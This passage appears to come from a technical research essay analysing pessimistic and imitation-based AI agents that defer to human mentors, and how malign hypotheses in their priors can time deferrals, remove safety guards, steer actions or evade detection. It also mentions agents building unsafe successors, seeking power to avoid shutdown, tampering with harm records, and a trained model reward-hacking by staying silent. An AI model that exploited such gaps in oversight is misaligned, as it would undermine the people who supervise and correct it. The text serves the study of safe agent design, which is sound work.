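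Cohen is right about the algorithm, which asks as often as its rule requires. Christiano's argument depends on a limit on the number of questions, which the definition doesn't contain but any real operator would have. Cohen himself said he meant the long-run percentage of steps that people would tolerate spending on questions, not a fixed total. On that measure, delaying a betrayal long enough can count as a success even if it eventually leads to a question.

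The pessimistic agent's deferrals can also be spread out without any strategy. The guards for "step n is reached" force deferrals one step at a time because each guard has a different number in its program. This happens whether or not simulated agents would volunteer to betray early.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Stronger assumptions about the world allow bounds on both the agent's mistakes and its questions to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that starts with no knowledge, can't reset its environment and may never see the same state twice. When asked, a mentor shows the agent what they would do in the current state. The key assumption is *local generalization*. The agent can measure the distance between states, and what it learned in one state applies to nearby ones, though less reliably as the distance grows. It can therefore ask for help when it is far from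 any familiar state and act alone otherwise.

They prove that total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so regret per step and questions per step both tend to 0. Regret is the difference between the agent's total reward and the mentor's when both start from the same state, so it includes the reward lost after an early disaster, which Cohen and Hutter's comparison leaves out.

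The regret bound grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the dimension of the state space. Ignoring constant factors, the bound over a million steps is about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten, so in ten dimensions the guarantee is weak until T is very large.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the weight of the true model or the number of malign ones. But local generalization rules out many possibilities that make the pessimistic agent defer. A guard model predicts that a familiar action in familiar surroundings will suddenly bring ruin because the step counter has reached some number. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, that prediction matters only if the distance measure depends heavily on the counter. Designers would need good reason to trust the measure, since an agent that wrongly judges a dangerous state to be close to a safe one won't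 ask the mentor for help.

### Whether uselessness is a safe failure

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen argues that excessive caution is a graceful failure. If the agent hands every decision to a trusted mentor, the worst result is that it is useless. As remedies, Cohen suggests that training data can show that some courses of action turn out fine, and that designers can look for methods that make bad models more complicated, so that less pessimism is enough.

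A third remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about only some questions. With a collection of true statements and lies, the designers could make the agent use the worst case for "Am I telling a lie right now?" and the average for everything else. The idea about Tuesday ferries would then have little effect on its travel plans.

This would stop most false condemnations from acting as vetoes. But averaging brings back the danger of false promises on every question the designers leave out. They have to know which questions matter, whereas the 2020 agent was meant to avoid failures that nobody had described. A malign hypothesis could also predict, on the chosen question, that everything the agent might say is a lie, though labelled examples would limit this.

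A general halt might not be harmless either. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano listed as an open problem whether it is safe to wait and defer, since all the aligned systems might block at the same time. The step guards would cause this in identical pessimistic agents that started together, because each would stop at the same step numbers. A mentor who can supervise one agent may not be able to take over from a thousand at once.

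The graceful-failure argument also depends on what people do with a useless agent. They may replace it with a less cautious design or lower β until the agent starts working. In the example with a hundred malign hypotheses, lowering β to 0.85 does no harm, because the true model has 90 per cent of the weight. But if a malign hypothesis has 70 per cent, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.6 removes the true model from the set, as in the earlier example where a false promise led the agent to C. The operators see frequent requests for help in the first case and may see them in the second, so they can't tell from the requests whether lowering β is safe.

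Even when the true model has most of the weight, lowering β removes protection along with the unwanted deferrals. With a weight of 0.9 on the true model and 1 − β = 10⁻⁹, the agent must consider the guard for any unprecedented event whose check adds at most 29 bits, but it is also forced to defer more than 5,600 times at the start. Raising 1 − β to 10⁻⁶ cuts the initial run to 33 deferrals, but guarantees a guard only for events whose checks add at most 19 bits. A guard against a real disaster can have the same weight as a guard against "step 5,000 is reached", so changing β can't remove one and keep the other.

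## What a malign hypothesis can gain from the mentor's answers

Each deferral gives a specific person a specific decision at a specific time. The mentor's action changes the world, and the result enters the history from which the agent learns. A hypothesis that influences when the agent defers can therefore also influence what the mentor does and which actions have a precedent afterwards. The claim that malign hypotheses only cause caution depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the agent defers.

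### More weight, fewer questions

In the steering example, the malign hypothesis predicts only 0.1 for A and B, so the agent prefers C and defers, with probability 0.15, only when it draws the true model. If the malign hypothesis has weight w, the chance of deferring is therefore (1 − w) × 0.15. At β = 0.995 this gives:

| Weight of the malign hypothesis | Action the agent prefers | Chance of deferring | Average wait for a deferral |
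|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | B | 0 | no deferral |
| 0.1 | C | 13.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.5 | C | 7.5% | 13 steps |
| 0.9 | C | 1.5% | 67 steps |
| 0.99 | C | 0.15% | 667 steps |

At a weight of 0.001, the agent leaves the malign hypothesis out of the considered set and takes B, and the first reward eliminates the hypothesis. When the hypothesis has just enough weight to enter the set, the chance of deferring rises from zero to almost 15 per cent. More weight then lowers that chance, because the agent draws the malign hypothesis more often, and under that hypothesis the mentor would earn only 0.1. The hypothesis therefore leads the agent to a bad action and also makes it expect little from the mentor, who could correct it.

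This pattern follows from the definition of the deferral rule, though Cohen and Hutter don't state it as a result. It doesn't weaken their precedent theorem, because the proof uses only the zero condition, which involves no random draw. But it does mean the agent takes longer to catch up with its mentor.

### Promising that the mentor will do well

A malign hypothesis can also make the agent ask the mentor more often. Suppose it predicts a reward of 1 for A and the correct rewards for B and C. The agent's plan doesn't change, because A's pessimistic value is still 0.8 and B's is 0.9. But whenever the agent draws this hypothesis, X is 1 and the gap is 0.1, so by definition it defers with probability 0.05. If the hypothesis has a weight of 0.7, the agent defers on 3.5 per cent of steps, whereas with the true model alone it would never defer.

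A single hypothesis can't lead the agent to ask many questions in this way. To predict a good result for the mentor, it has to predict high rewards for the mentor's actions, so it can't also make those actions look bad. If the agent considers only this hypothesis and the true model, Y can't fall below 0.8, and the chance of deferring is at most 10 per cent. Two hypotheses can make the agent defer more often. If one predicts 1 for A and the other predicts 0.01 for every action, Y is 0.01, and the agent defers almost half the time when it draws the first.

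A hypothesis that triggers the zero condition makes the learner ask the mentor at one exact step, and the next reward then eliminates the hypothesis. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen treated a triggered question as a defeat for the simulated agent that caused it. That is right if the agent wanted the learner to act on a false prediction. But if it wanted the human to make a particular decision at a particular time, then it wanted the question to be asked, and being eliminated afterwards may not matter to it.

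### Whether asking is always harmless

The algorithm Kosoy sketched uses her assumption that a question can't make safe behaviour unsafe. The learner predicts whether a human will choose 0 or 1. Every hypothesis makes a definite prediction, and malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε. At each step the learner separately adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and those that predict 1. It outputs 0 if the total for 0 is larger by more than ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. The rule for outputting 1 is symmetric. If neither rule applies, the learner asks the human.

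Suppose ε is 0.1, and the benign hypotheses put 0.52 on 0 and 0.38 on 1. If malign hypotheses with a weight of 0.1 also predict 0, the learner outputs 0. If they predict 1, the lead shrinks to 0.04 and the learner asks the human. The malign hypotheses can't make it output 1, but they can determine whether it asks. Kosoy's assumption covers this remaining influence, so her remark that people should question the assumption is important.

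The mentor in Cohen and Hutter's design follows a policy that may depend on the whole history, including the time of day. Suppose an experienced operator supervises a plant by day and a trainee does so at night. A malign hypothesis predicts correctly for months, then predicts zero reward from 4 a.m. one day, just as a pump starts to behave oddly. The agent would have managed the pump correctly by itself, but it defers to the trainee, who makes a mistake.

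The mentor therefore has to be safe at every moment when a hypothesis can cause the agent to defer, not just on average. A hypothesis can also prevent deferral when the mentor's answer would help most, by predicting a bad outcome from the mentor's likely action at those moments and predicting correctly at all others.

### When many agents stop at once

Christiano worries that all aligned systems might block simultaneously. In the 2020 design, this would mean every agent asking for help at the same step, and the risk depends on which part of the deferral rule a hypothesis triggers. Suppose a thousand identical agents each give the true model a weight of 0.3 and a malign hypothesis a weight of 0.7. If the malign hypothesis predicts 0.1 for every action, each agent independently defers with probability 0.105, so about 105 agents ask at any given step. If it predicts 0 for every action, all thousand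 ask at once.

Different experiences don't necessarily protect the agents. A hypothesis that copies an agent's true model until a certain date keeps the same weight relative to that model until then, whatever the agent has observed. If the agents share a prior and a sufficiently high β, they can all have such a hypothesis in their considered sets when the date arrives. Trained systems may have a similar weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI outputs more correlated than those of comparable humans.

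If ten people are available to act as mentors, 990 of the thousand agents get no answer. Cohen and Hutter assume in their definition that the mentor always chooses an action, so they don't specify what an agent should do without an answer. A real system would have some default, such as stopping or keeping its last setting. That default would in effect be the mentor's policy, and the designers would need to know that it was safe for all 990 agents to follow it at once.

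Some forms of oversight need far fewer people. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a system that predicts what a human overseer would say about each decision and acts on the prediction immediately. It consults the human only occasionally, for example with a probability of 0.001 per cent per decision, and the answer can arrive long after the decision. If 5,000 machines in a warehouse each needed feedback a hundred times a day, the overseer would review about five decisions a day, so one person could supervise them all. When a pessimistic agent defers, it needs the mentor to act immediately, so an organization with enough staff for occasional review could be badly short of mentors if all its pessimistic agents deferred at once.

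Kosoy replied to Christiano that people needn't start with a huge population of machines, and could begin with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world. She expected it to find better solutions than people could. This would avoid simultaneous blocking at first, but the project would still need a mentor who could safely take over whenever it stopped, and its later recommendations might involve many agents again.

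### Who takes the action

In the same discussion, Kosoy pointed out that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. For example, a bank may let through a large payment that a manager orders but hold the same payment for review if software orders it. Simulated beings that want the payment to go through then gain nothing if the agent orders it, but they do gain if the agent defers when the manager is likely to order it.

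Cohen and Hutter's formalism can't represent this difference, because a world-model's inputs don't record who chose each action. Suppose action A earns a reward of 0.8 when the mentor takes it, because the staff cooperate, but only 0.4 when the agent does. No world-model can predict the reward correctly in both cases. At best, it can estimate from the history how likely the agent was to defer, and predict a mixture of the two rewards. The process that produces the rewards therefore isn't a world-model in the required sense, so realizability fails and the theorems no longer apply.

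The obvious repair is to record who chose each action and let the world-models use the record, but this creates a new problem, which also follows from the definitions. "The agent acts on its own" is now an event, and the guard model for that event predicts zero reward forever after it happens. Nothing the mentor does can refute this guard model. If it is in the considered set, each of the agent's own plans has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent defers at every step.

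Lowering β enough to exclude this guard would free the agent to act, but it could also exclude guards against more complicated events. A program needs only a few bits to check whether the agent has acted, so this guard has more weight than most others. The agent can learn from its mentor's example only because its hypotheses treat an action the same whether the mentor or the agent takes it.

### How one answer can remove a guard

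Once the mentor has caused an event E, E's guard model is refuted and the precedent theorem no longer protects against E. A malign hypothesis can bring this about by making the agent defer at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter don't discuss such a case, but their definitions allow it.

Suppose action A runs a plant normally, for a reward of 0.8. B runs it with a safety interlock switched off, for 0.9, and C runs it at half speed, for 0.5. The mentor takes A unless an alarm shows that the interlock is faulty, in which case the mentor takes B and watches the plant closely. Nobody has taken B yet. The true model has a weight of 0.6, a malign hypothesis has 0.2, the guard model for "someone takes B" has 0.12, and lighter models share the remaining 0.08. The agent cares only about the next reward, and at β = 0.9 it considers the first three models.

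1. Before the alarm, the malign hypothesis predicts the same rewards as the true model. The guard gives B a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent takes A.
2. When the alarm sounds, the malign hypothesis predicts 0 for A and C, and 0.9 for B. The guard still predicts 0 for B. Every action now has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent defers.
3. The mentor takes B and receives 0.9. This eliminates the guard, which predicted 0, but the malign hypothesis predicted 0.9 and survives.
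4. The true model and the malign hypothesis now have a joint weight above 0.9, so the agent considers only these two. Both predict 0.9 for B. The agent takes B from then on, even after the alarm has stopped, and never defers because the mentor would earn no more.

Triggering the zero condition normally eliminates the hypothesis responsible. Here the malign hypothesis loses nothing, because its false predictions are about A and C, which the mentor doesn't take. The guard, which exists to protect the agent, supplies the zero for B, which helps trigger the deferral that eliminates the guard.

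The agent might have reached the same point without a malign hypothesis. Under the true model, the mentor's choice during an alarm is worth 0.9 and the agent's own plan is worth 0.8, so the agent would ask the mentor at about 4 per cent of alarms if each lasted one step. The mentor would then set the precedent after about 27 alarms on average, instead of at the first alarm as happens with the malign hypothesis.

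Narrower guards can survive the mentor's action. The guard for "someone takes B while no alarm is sounding" does, and it would stop the agent from switching off the interlock in normal operation. But if the extra condition adds eight bits to the program, its weight is only 1/256 of the first guard's, or about 0.0005, and it is certain to be in the considered set only if β is at least about 0.9995. A guard for the accident that the interlock prevents also survives until the accident happens, but it stops the agent from taking B only if the program can recognize in advance that B will lead to the accident.

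Each later time someone takes B also has its own guard. Ebtekar and Cohen extend their safety bound to repeated events by counting the extra bits a program needs to wait for the nth occurrence. If we apply the same count to guard models and ignore a constant factor, the second guard has about a fifth of the first guard's weight, the tenth about 1/120, and the hundredth about 1/4,400. The agent therefore loses this protection gradually as precedents accumulate.

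In the plant, the guard for the second occurrence would have a weight of about 0.024, so at β = 0.98 the agent must consider it. Every action therefore still has a pessimistic value of 0 after the mentor's first answer, and the agent defers again. If the alarm is still sounding, the mentor takes B again, which eliminates the second guard. During a long alarm, the mentor could eliminate one guard after another until the rest had too little weight for the agent to consider. A higher β makes this take longer but doesn't prevent it.

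### Mentors in situations they did not create

The mentor in the plant switched off the interlock for a good reason and did no harm, but harm came when the agent continued without the mentor's reason or close attention. Designers who check only whether a mentor's own actions are safe would miss this problem.

A similar problem arises because the mentor chooses only one action at a time. Suppose the mentor opens a drain, intending to close it at the next step, but the agent then takes over and leaves it open. The mentor's policy is safe if the mentor isn't interrupted, and the agent's policy might be safe if it had never deferred. Kosoy noted a related difficulty for the imitation learner, that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes a long program to describe, even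 given a description of the human's behaviour. Leaving a drain open halfway through a procedure doesn't seem to need a long program, so this assumption may not hold for every mentor.

The mentor could avoid starting any task that takes more than one step, but this would be a different policy from the one people had seen the mentor follow safely. It might also work badly in an emergency, when the only safe procedure may take several steps.

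The agent is also especially likely to defer in emergencies. Suppose a sensor detects smoke for the first time. Any next action will complete the event "someone acts after smoke has appeared", so if the guard for this event is in the considered set, the agent defers. Designers would often want this, but it means the mentor often has to act in situations that nobody has seen the mentor handle.

The agent may have helped to create those situations. Suppose the mentor is a human driver who brakes hard whenever something looks wrong, which is safe on the dry roads where the designers observed the driver. A malign hypothesis could predict low reward for every route except one over ice, then zero reward for every action once the car is on the ice. The agent then defers to the driver, who brakes, and the car skids and crashes. Under the precedent theorem, the crash counts as the mentor's doing,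 like the burst tank.

Ebtekar and Cohen recognize this limitation in their own agent. Its safety guarantees depend on the mentors never causing a bad event, and they say researchers must study how feasible this is when each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its safeguards, and that a mentor who takes over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

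### Acting safely and recognizing danger

A mentor who acts for the agent still needs to know less than one who has to catch the agent's mistakes. In a 2018 method by William Saunders and colleagues, a human watches a learning agent and blocks catastrophic actions until an automatic overseer has learned to do the same. The human has to recognize every dangerous action the agent proposes. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentors only need to know one safe action. The same is true of the mentor in the 2020 design.

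Avoiding a danger can be much easier than recognizing it. Someone who knows no chemistry can safely leave a shelf of bottles alone, but couldn't say which of a thousand proposed mixtures would produce a poisonous gas. Cohen and Hutter similarly note that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet people may still trust the mentor not to stumble into it, because the sequence is so complicated.

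This advantage depends on the mentor having a safe action that is easy to find. Leaving the bottles alone is safe if nobody has mixed anything yet. If the agent has already combined two of them and the flask is heating up, doing nothing may be dangerous, and choosing a safe action can require the same knowledge of the reaction as recognizing a dangerous one. A malign hypothesis that can steer the agent into such a situation before making it defer can therefore undermine the design's assumption that the mentor will act safely.

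## Designs that change what a malign hypothesis can do

In the 2020 agent, a malign hypothesis needs little more than to be in the considered set to influence both the agent's plans and its deferrals. Several later designs still ask a human for help but combine their hypotheses differently, which changes how much weight a malign hypothesis needs and how it can affect the agent once it has that weight.

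### Copying the mentor

A learner that ignores reward can't be steered by false predictions about reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines the imitation learner from the 2021 discussion, which only tries to act as its mentor would. Each of its hypotheses is a model of the mentor that gives a probability for every action the mentor might take next.

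The learner ranks these models by posterior weight. It considers a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any considered model gives it. If the considered models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the learner asks the mentor to choose.

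In the three-action example, the mentor always takes A, so the true model gives B and C a probability of 0. As long as that model is in the set, the learner never takes B or C by itself. If a malign model assigns probability 1 to the mentor taking C, it gives A a probability of 0. The lowest probability across the models is then 0 for all three actions, so the learner asks, and the mentor takes A. With this mentor, malign models can only make the learner ask. The drawback is that the learner never takes B, although B has a higher reward than A.

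A malign hypothesis can do more when the mentor acts partly at random. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin between a good action and a bad one, and a malign model is certain of the bad one. The lowest probability that any model assigns is 0 for the good action and 0.5 for the bad one, so θ is 0.5. The learner takes the bad action itself half the time and asks the mentor the other half, and the mentor takes the bad action half the times it is asked. The total probability of the bad action is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, up from 0.5 if the mentor always acted.

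This is the largest increase possible for that value of θ. Let p be the mentor's probability of taking some action. If the true model is in the considered set, the learner takes the action by itself with probability at most p, because it uses the lowest estimate. It asks with probability θ, and the mentor then takes the action with probability p. So

P[ the action happens ] ≤ p + θp = (1 + θ) × p.

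Cohen and colleagues use this inequality in their proofs about unlikely events. An action the mentor would never take keeps a probability of 0, and no action can become more than twice as likely at a single step. The factors multiply over many steps, so ten bad actions in a row have a probability of about 5.6 per cent with the malign model in the set, compared with about 0.1 per cent with the mentor alone.

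The true model also has to stay in the set. Suppose α is 0.01 and the two models start with equal weight. Each time the learner asks and the mentor takes the bad action, the malign model's weight doubles relative to the true one. The true model drops out if this happens seven times before the mentor first takes the good action, which has a 1 in 128 chance. The learner then takes the bad action at every step and never asks again, so it never finds out that the malign model is wrong. By the general theorem, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight, so the risk of it dropping out here is at most 2 per cent.

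### Small shifts that last

A malign model does more damage in the long run if it is less ambitious. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen noted that even if a simulated agent can't avoid triggering a question, it can still nudge the learner from one action the human might take to another.

The coin-tossing mentor example shows how large this effect can be in total. If a malign model gives the bad action a probability of 0.5 + d and the good one 0.5 − d, then θ is d, and the bad action's total probability is 0.5 + d/2. A smaller d has less effect per step, but the learner also asks less often and learns less from each answer. The table gives rough averages for a malign model that starts with the same weight as the true one and is dropped from the set when its weight falls below 1 per cent. In the first row, one good action from the mentor eliminates the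 malign model.

| d | Bad action's probability | Steps before the malign model drops out | Extra bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 2,250 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 2.3 million | 11,500 |

The evidence per question shrinks roughly as d², and the learner asks with probability d, so exposing the model takes a number of steps proportional to 1/d³. This matches the form of the paper's limit on questions. If the mentor has n possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

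n × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, θ can't stay above any fixed level forever, though the learner may still ask infinitely many questions. The finite sum also implies that the expected number of questions in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

The constants are very large. Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on an invented travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million models of her choices and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. The learner asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. If all the models had equal prior weight, the formula would allow a sum of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The learner did far better than the guarantee, but none of the models in the test was malign.

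In the 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano asked how many questions it would take to bring the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the human's own. He guessed that the number must grow at least as fast as 1/ε. Cohen answered that his closest bound had a constant factor of about 40 and also depended on the true model's prior weight. He was 75 per cent confident that this was a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm.

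The imitation learner also copes better when the world responds differently to the mentor and the machine, because its history records who chose each action and it doesn't have to predict the consequences. The limits on how many questions it asks and on its risk of losing the true model therefore hold in any environment. Only the theorems about how events unfold require what the paper calls *fairness*, meaning that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to the record of who chose each action.

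### Counting votes

In the imitation learner, a single malign model in the considered set can force a question to the human. Vanessa Kosoy's sketch makes this harder by adding up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. The learner asks the human unless one total exceeds the other by more than ε or all surviving hypotheses agree.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the benign hypotheses are split 0.6 to 0.3. If malign hypotheses with the full weight of 0.1 all agree with the smaller side, the larger side still leads by 0.2, and the learner answers without asking. Malign hypotheses can make the learner ask only when the benign ones are nearly tied or when few of them are left.

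The number of questions also depends on δ, a lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight. At the start, Kosoy discards every hypothesis with less weight than δ. The number of questions then has two parts.

1. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only if the two sides are almost equal. Either answer removes nearly half of the surviving weight, so about log(1/ε) questions bring the total down to around ε.
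2. After that, each answer still removes at least one hypothesis. Each has a weight of at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more questions.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this comes to about 7 questions in the first part and 1,000 in the second. Once the total has fallen to ε, no lead can exceed ε, so the learner asks at every disagreement. From then on, any surviving malign hypothesis can force a question just as it could in the imitation learner. But if the true hypothesis has a weight above 2ε, malign hypotheses can force a question only in combination with mistaken benign ones.

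The sketch needs assumptions that the imitation learner doesn't. Every hypothesis must make definite predictions, and the learner must be safe when it uses any part of the prior that contains no malign hypotheses. Kosoy found the second assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification. The designers must also know an upper limit on the malign weight. Suppose they set ε to 0.1, but the malign hypotheses have a weight of 0.3 and the surviving benign ones have 0.15. If the malign hypotheses all agree, they lead by 0.15 and determine the output. In the imitation learner, the true model could have blocked that output.

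Christiano accepted the count for humans who act deterministically. For humans who act partly at random, he expected the count to grow as (ε/δ)², because malign hypotheses could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making a definite false prediction. He was also concerned that running enough hypotheses to hold this vote could multiply the computation required by ε/δ, which he feared was very high.

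### Averaging with an imagined loss

Neither of these learners can improve on its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen return to an agent that maximizes reward, but they replace the minimum over hypotheses with a weighted average. The agent is cautious because its hypotheses may predict losses as large as −L, although true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. They call the design Golden Handcuffs because, after a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

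The agent hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the best average value falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and then follows one of its mentors for a run of steps. These runs slowly get longer, and the agent learns from them what the mentors can achieve.

A hypothesis doesn't need much weight to trigger the first rule. Suppose hypotheses with a joint weight of q predict a loss of L at every step from now on, whatever the agent does. The others can predict at most 1, so the average value is at most

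(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(L + 1).

This is −1 or less if q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,000, a weight of 0.2 per cent is enough.

The safety guarantee depends on the same arithmetic. The agent uses the universal prior, so for any event that a short program can recognize, some hypotheses predict permanent loss once that event has happened. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a fixed constant, the agent never takes the action that first makes the event happen, so only a mentor can take it.

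This guarantee is stronger than the 2020 agent's in one respect. A malign hypothesis can't weaken the protection by splitting the weight between two guard models, because an average adds their weights together. In the earlier example, one guard with a weight of 0.0009 was replaced by two with weights of 0.00036 and 0.0006. With L = 2,500, a joint weight of 0.0008 is enough to block the event, so the protection holds both before and after the split. It also holds if every other hypothesis predicts the highest possible reward, because the calculation already assumes this. The guarantee doesn't depend on the true model's weight, and it has no small probability of failure, unlike the 2020 agent's.

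### How often the mentors have to step in

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a limit on the deferrals that the value rule causes, provided that true rewards are never negative. Their expected number over the agent's whole lifetime is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)).

With L = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the true model, this is about 693,000. The 2020 agent has no such figure.

Despite its logarithm, the bound is consistent with Christiano's argument that the number of questions must grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the true hypothesis's prior weight, because the bound is also proportional to L. If each of N equally weighted hypotheses threatens a loss at a different time, the agent defers to every threat only if 1/N is at least 2/(L + 1), so L must be at least 2N − 1. With a smaller L, the agent asks less often because it ignores some of the threats.

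With γ = 0.9, the random runs may take up to about 345,000 of the first million steps, but less than 1 per cent of the first trillion. In return, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, as long as the designers give that mentor a reasonable chance of selection. The number of steps on which it falls noticeably short grows roughly as T^(2/3). The constants are again large, so with a single mentor and the same L, γ and prior weight, the theorem's bound on the total squared shortfall is uninformative until about 2 × 10²⁵ steps have passed.

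A larger L covers more complicated events, but each extra bit in an event's description doubles both the L required and the limit on deferrals. Protection therefore conflicts with usefulness, as it does in the 2020 agent. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether any setting works for real tasks.

### What averaging gives back

The larger the loss a malign hypothesis predicts, the less weight it needs to change the agent's choice. In the three-action example with L = 1,000, ignoring guard models, a hypothesis that falsely predicts permanent loss after B and is right about everything else needs only about 0.01 per cent of the weight to make the agent prefer A. With 0.04 per cent, it can steer the agent to C by predicting permanent loss after both A and B. The average value is then still 0.5, far above −1, so the agent doesn't call a mentor under the value rule.

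A random run exposes the false threat as soon as a mentor takes A. The schedule of runs is fixed in advance, so a malign hypothesis can't make them rarer by gaining weight, as it can with deferrals in the 2020 agent. But the runs do become rarer over time. One begins about every ten steps after a thousand steps, and only about every thousand steps after a billion. A hypothesis that predicts correctly for a billion steps can then keep the agent on C for about a thousand steps. If no mentor ever takes B, a false threat about B alone still lasts forever.

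A malign hypothesis can also put the mentors in control for many steps in a row, whereas it could force only one deferral through the 2020 agent's zero condition. Suppose it predicts correct rewards until a certain date and permanent loss after that. With 10 per cent of the weight, L = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, it brings the value below −1 about 37 steps before that date. The mentors therefore choose about 38 actions in a row, and the hypothesis loses no weight until the last of them. If simulated beings want a particular person in charge at a particular time, this is more useful to them than a single deferral.

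Averaging also makes the agent vulnerable again to false promises of high reward. Suppose a malign hypothesis predicts the rewards of A and B correctly but predicts a reward of 1 for C. The 2020 agent values C at 0.5 as long as the true model is in its considered set. The averaging agent prefers C to B once the malign hypothesis has more than 80 per cent of the weight. If that weight is 90 per cent, the agent would choose C even if C were really worth only 0.01. Averaging therefore removes the lower bound on the true value of the agent's plan. The agent can discover that the prediction was false when it receives its first reward, but if the action is irreversible, the harm may already have happened.

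The imagined losses can still outweigh such promises for actions without a precedent. The danger lies in actions a mentor has already taken in other circumstances and in events too complicated for the chosen L. In Christiano's example, an agent that averages follows the false majority on the catastrophic decision unless the imagined losses stop it.

Ebtekar and Cohen list the possibility of an unsafe successor among their agent's limits, and it falls into this gap. The guarantee covers building a successor only if a short enough program can recognize that the agent is doing so. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust than one whose agent believes that its off switch does nothing. Such an agent might learn that people would dismantle it after pressing the switch, and then seek power to prevent this. In their design, the agent's own low estimate triggers the handover, so the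 handover doesn't depend on people noticing a problem. The agent is also uncomputable, and they can only suggest that neural networks might approximate it.

### Keeping a reward-maximizer close to a human

Language model developers commonly penalize a reward-trained model for straying from a *base policy* that imitates people. The penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much evidence the model's actions would give, on average, that they came from the model rather than the base policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues attribute this penalty's failure to how a Bayesian base policy averages its hypotheses about a human.

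If a hypothesis has weight v, the average gives any series of actions at least v times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. An agent that follows this hypothesis exactly therefore uses at most ln(1/v) nats of its budget over its whole lifetime. With a budget of 10 nats, it can follow any hypothesis with a weight of at least 1 in 22,000. The agent can therefore do whatever a malign hypothesis predicts, even if that hypothesis is almost certainly wrong about the human, provided that the behaviour earns enough reward for the agent to choose it.

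Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable hypotheses always exist under the universal prior. One of them copies a plausible model of the human until some simple, unprecedented event, and then predicts that the human will maximize reward. No amount of data from before the event can refute it. The hypothesis doesn't need to contain anyone who is plotting, because the agent that maximizes reward does the searching.

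They also trained a language model to play a teacher who receives reward when a simulated student's replies sound positive. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave it half the maximum reward. With 10 nats it partly did the same, and an automated judge preferred the untrained model's teaching in about 85 per cent of comparisons. In this experiment, the agent exploited a simple behaviour that people rarely exhibit. The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak for such a test.

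The proposed remedy is to use the imitation learner's lowest probabilities as the base policy. As long as the true model is in the learner's set, these probabilities never exceed the mentor's true ones, so a policy within the budget is at least as close to the real mentor as to the base policy. A malign hypothesis can no longer expand what the agent may do.

A malign hypothesis can still remove options. If the mentor tosses a coin and a malign model assigns probability 1 to the bad action, the good action's lowest probability under any model is 0, so its penalty is infinite. The bad action's penalty is only ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the budget allows a penalty of that size, the agent takes the bad action every time, even if it would have preferred the good one. The plain imitation learner would have taken the bad action 75 per cent of the time. If malign hypotheses between them rule out every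 action, the agent has to stop or ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this base policy in a practical system.

### A fixed limit on harm

The 2020 agent only compares plans with one another. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a guardrail that rejects a proposed action if its probability of causing harm exceeds a fixed limit under any hypothesis in the considered set.

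The set follows the same rule as the imitation learner's. The designers accept some risk δ. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. A malign hypothesis in the set can raise the highest estimate but can't lower it.

Suppose the limit on an action's probability of harm is 1 per cent, and a malign hypothesis rules out A and B by falsely predicting harm. It has then steered the agent to C, the only action left. But if C's true probability of harm were above 1 per cent, the true hypothesis would block it, and the agent would have nothing left to do. A malign hypothesis can therefore make the agent less useful by ruling out alternatives, but it can't make a dangerous action acceptable.

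The limit applies to each action separately, so a malign hypothesis still has some room to steer the agent. If the limit were 10 per cent and the hypothesis ruled out all actions except those just below it, the chance of harm over 25 steps would be about 93 per cent. The designers also need data about harm, and the data may be wrong. Until somebody tampers with the records, a hypothesis that defines harm as "recorded harm" predicts as well as one that defines it as actual harm. If α is low enough, the guardrail considers both hypotheses, so it can treat the first act of tampering as harmful.

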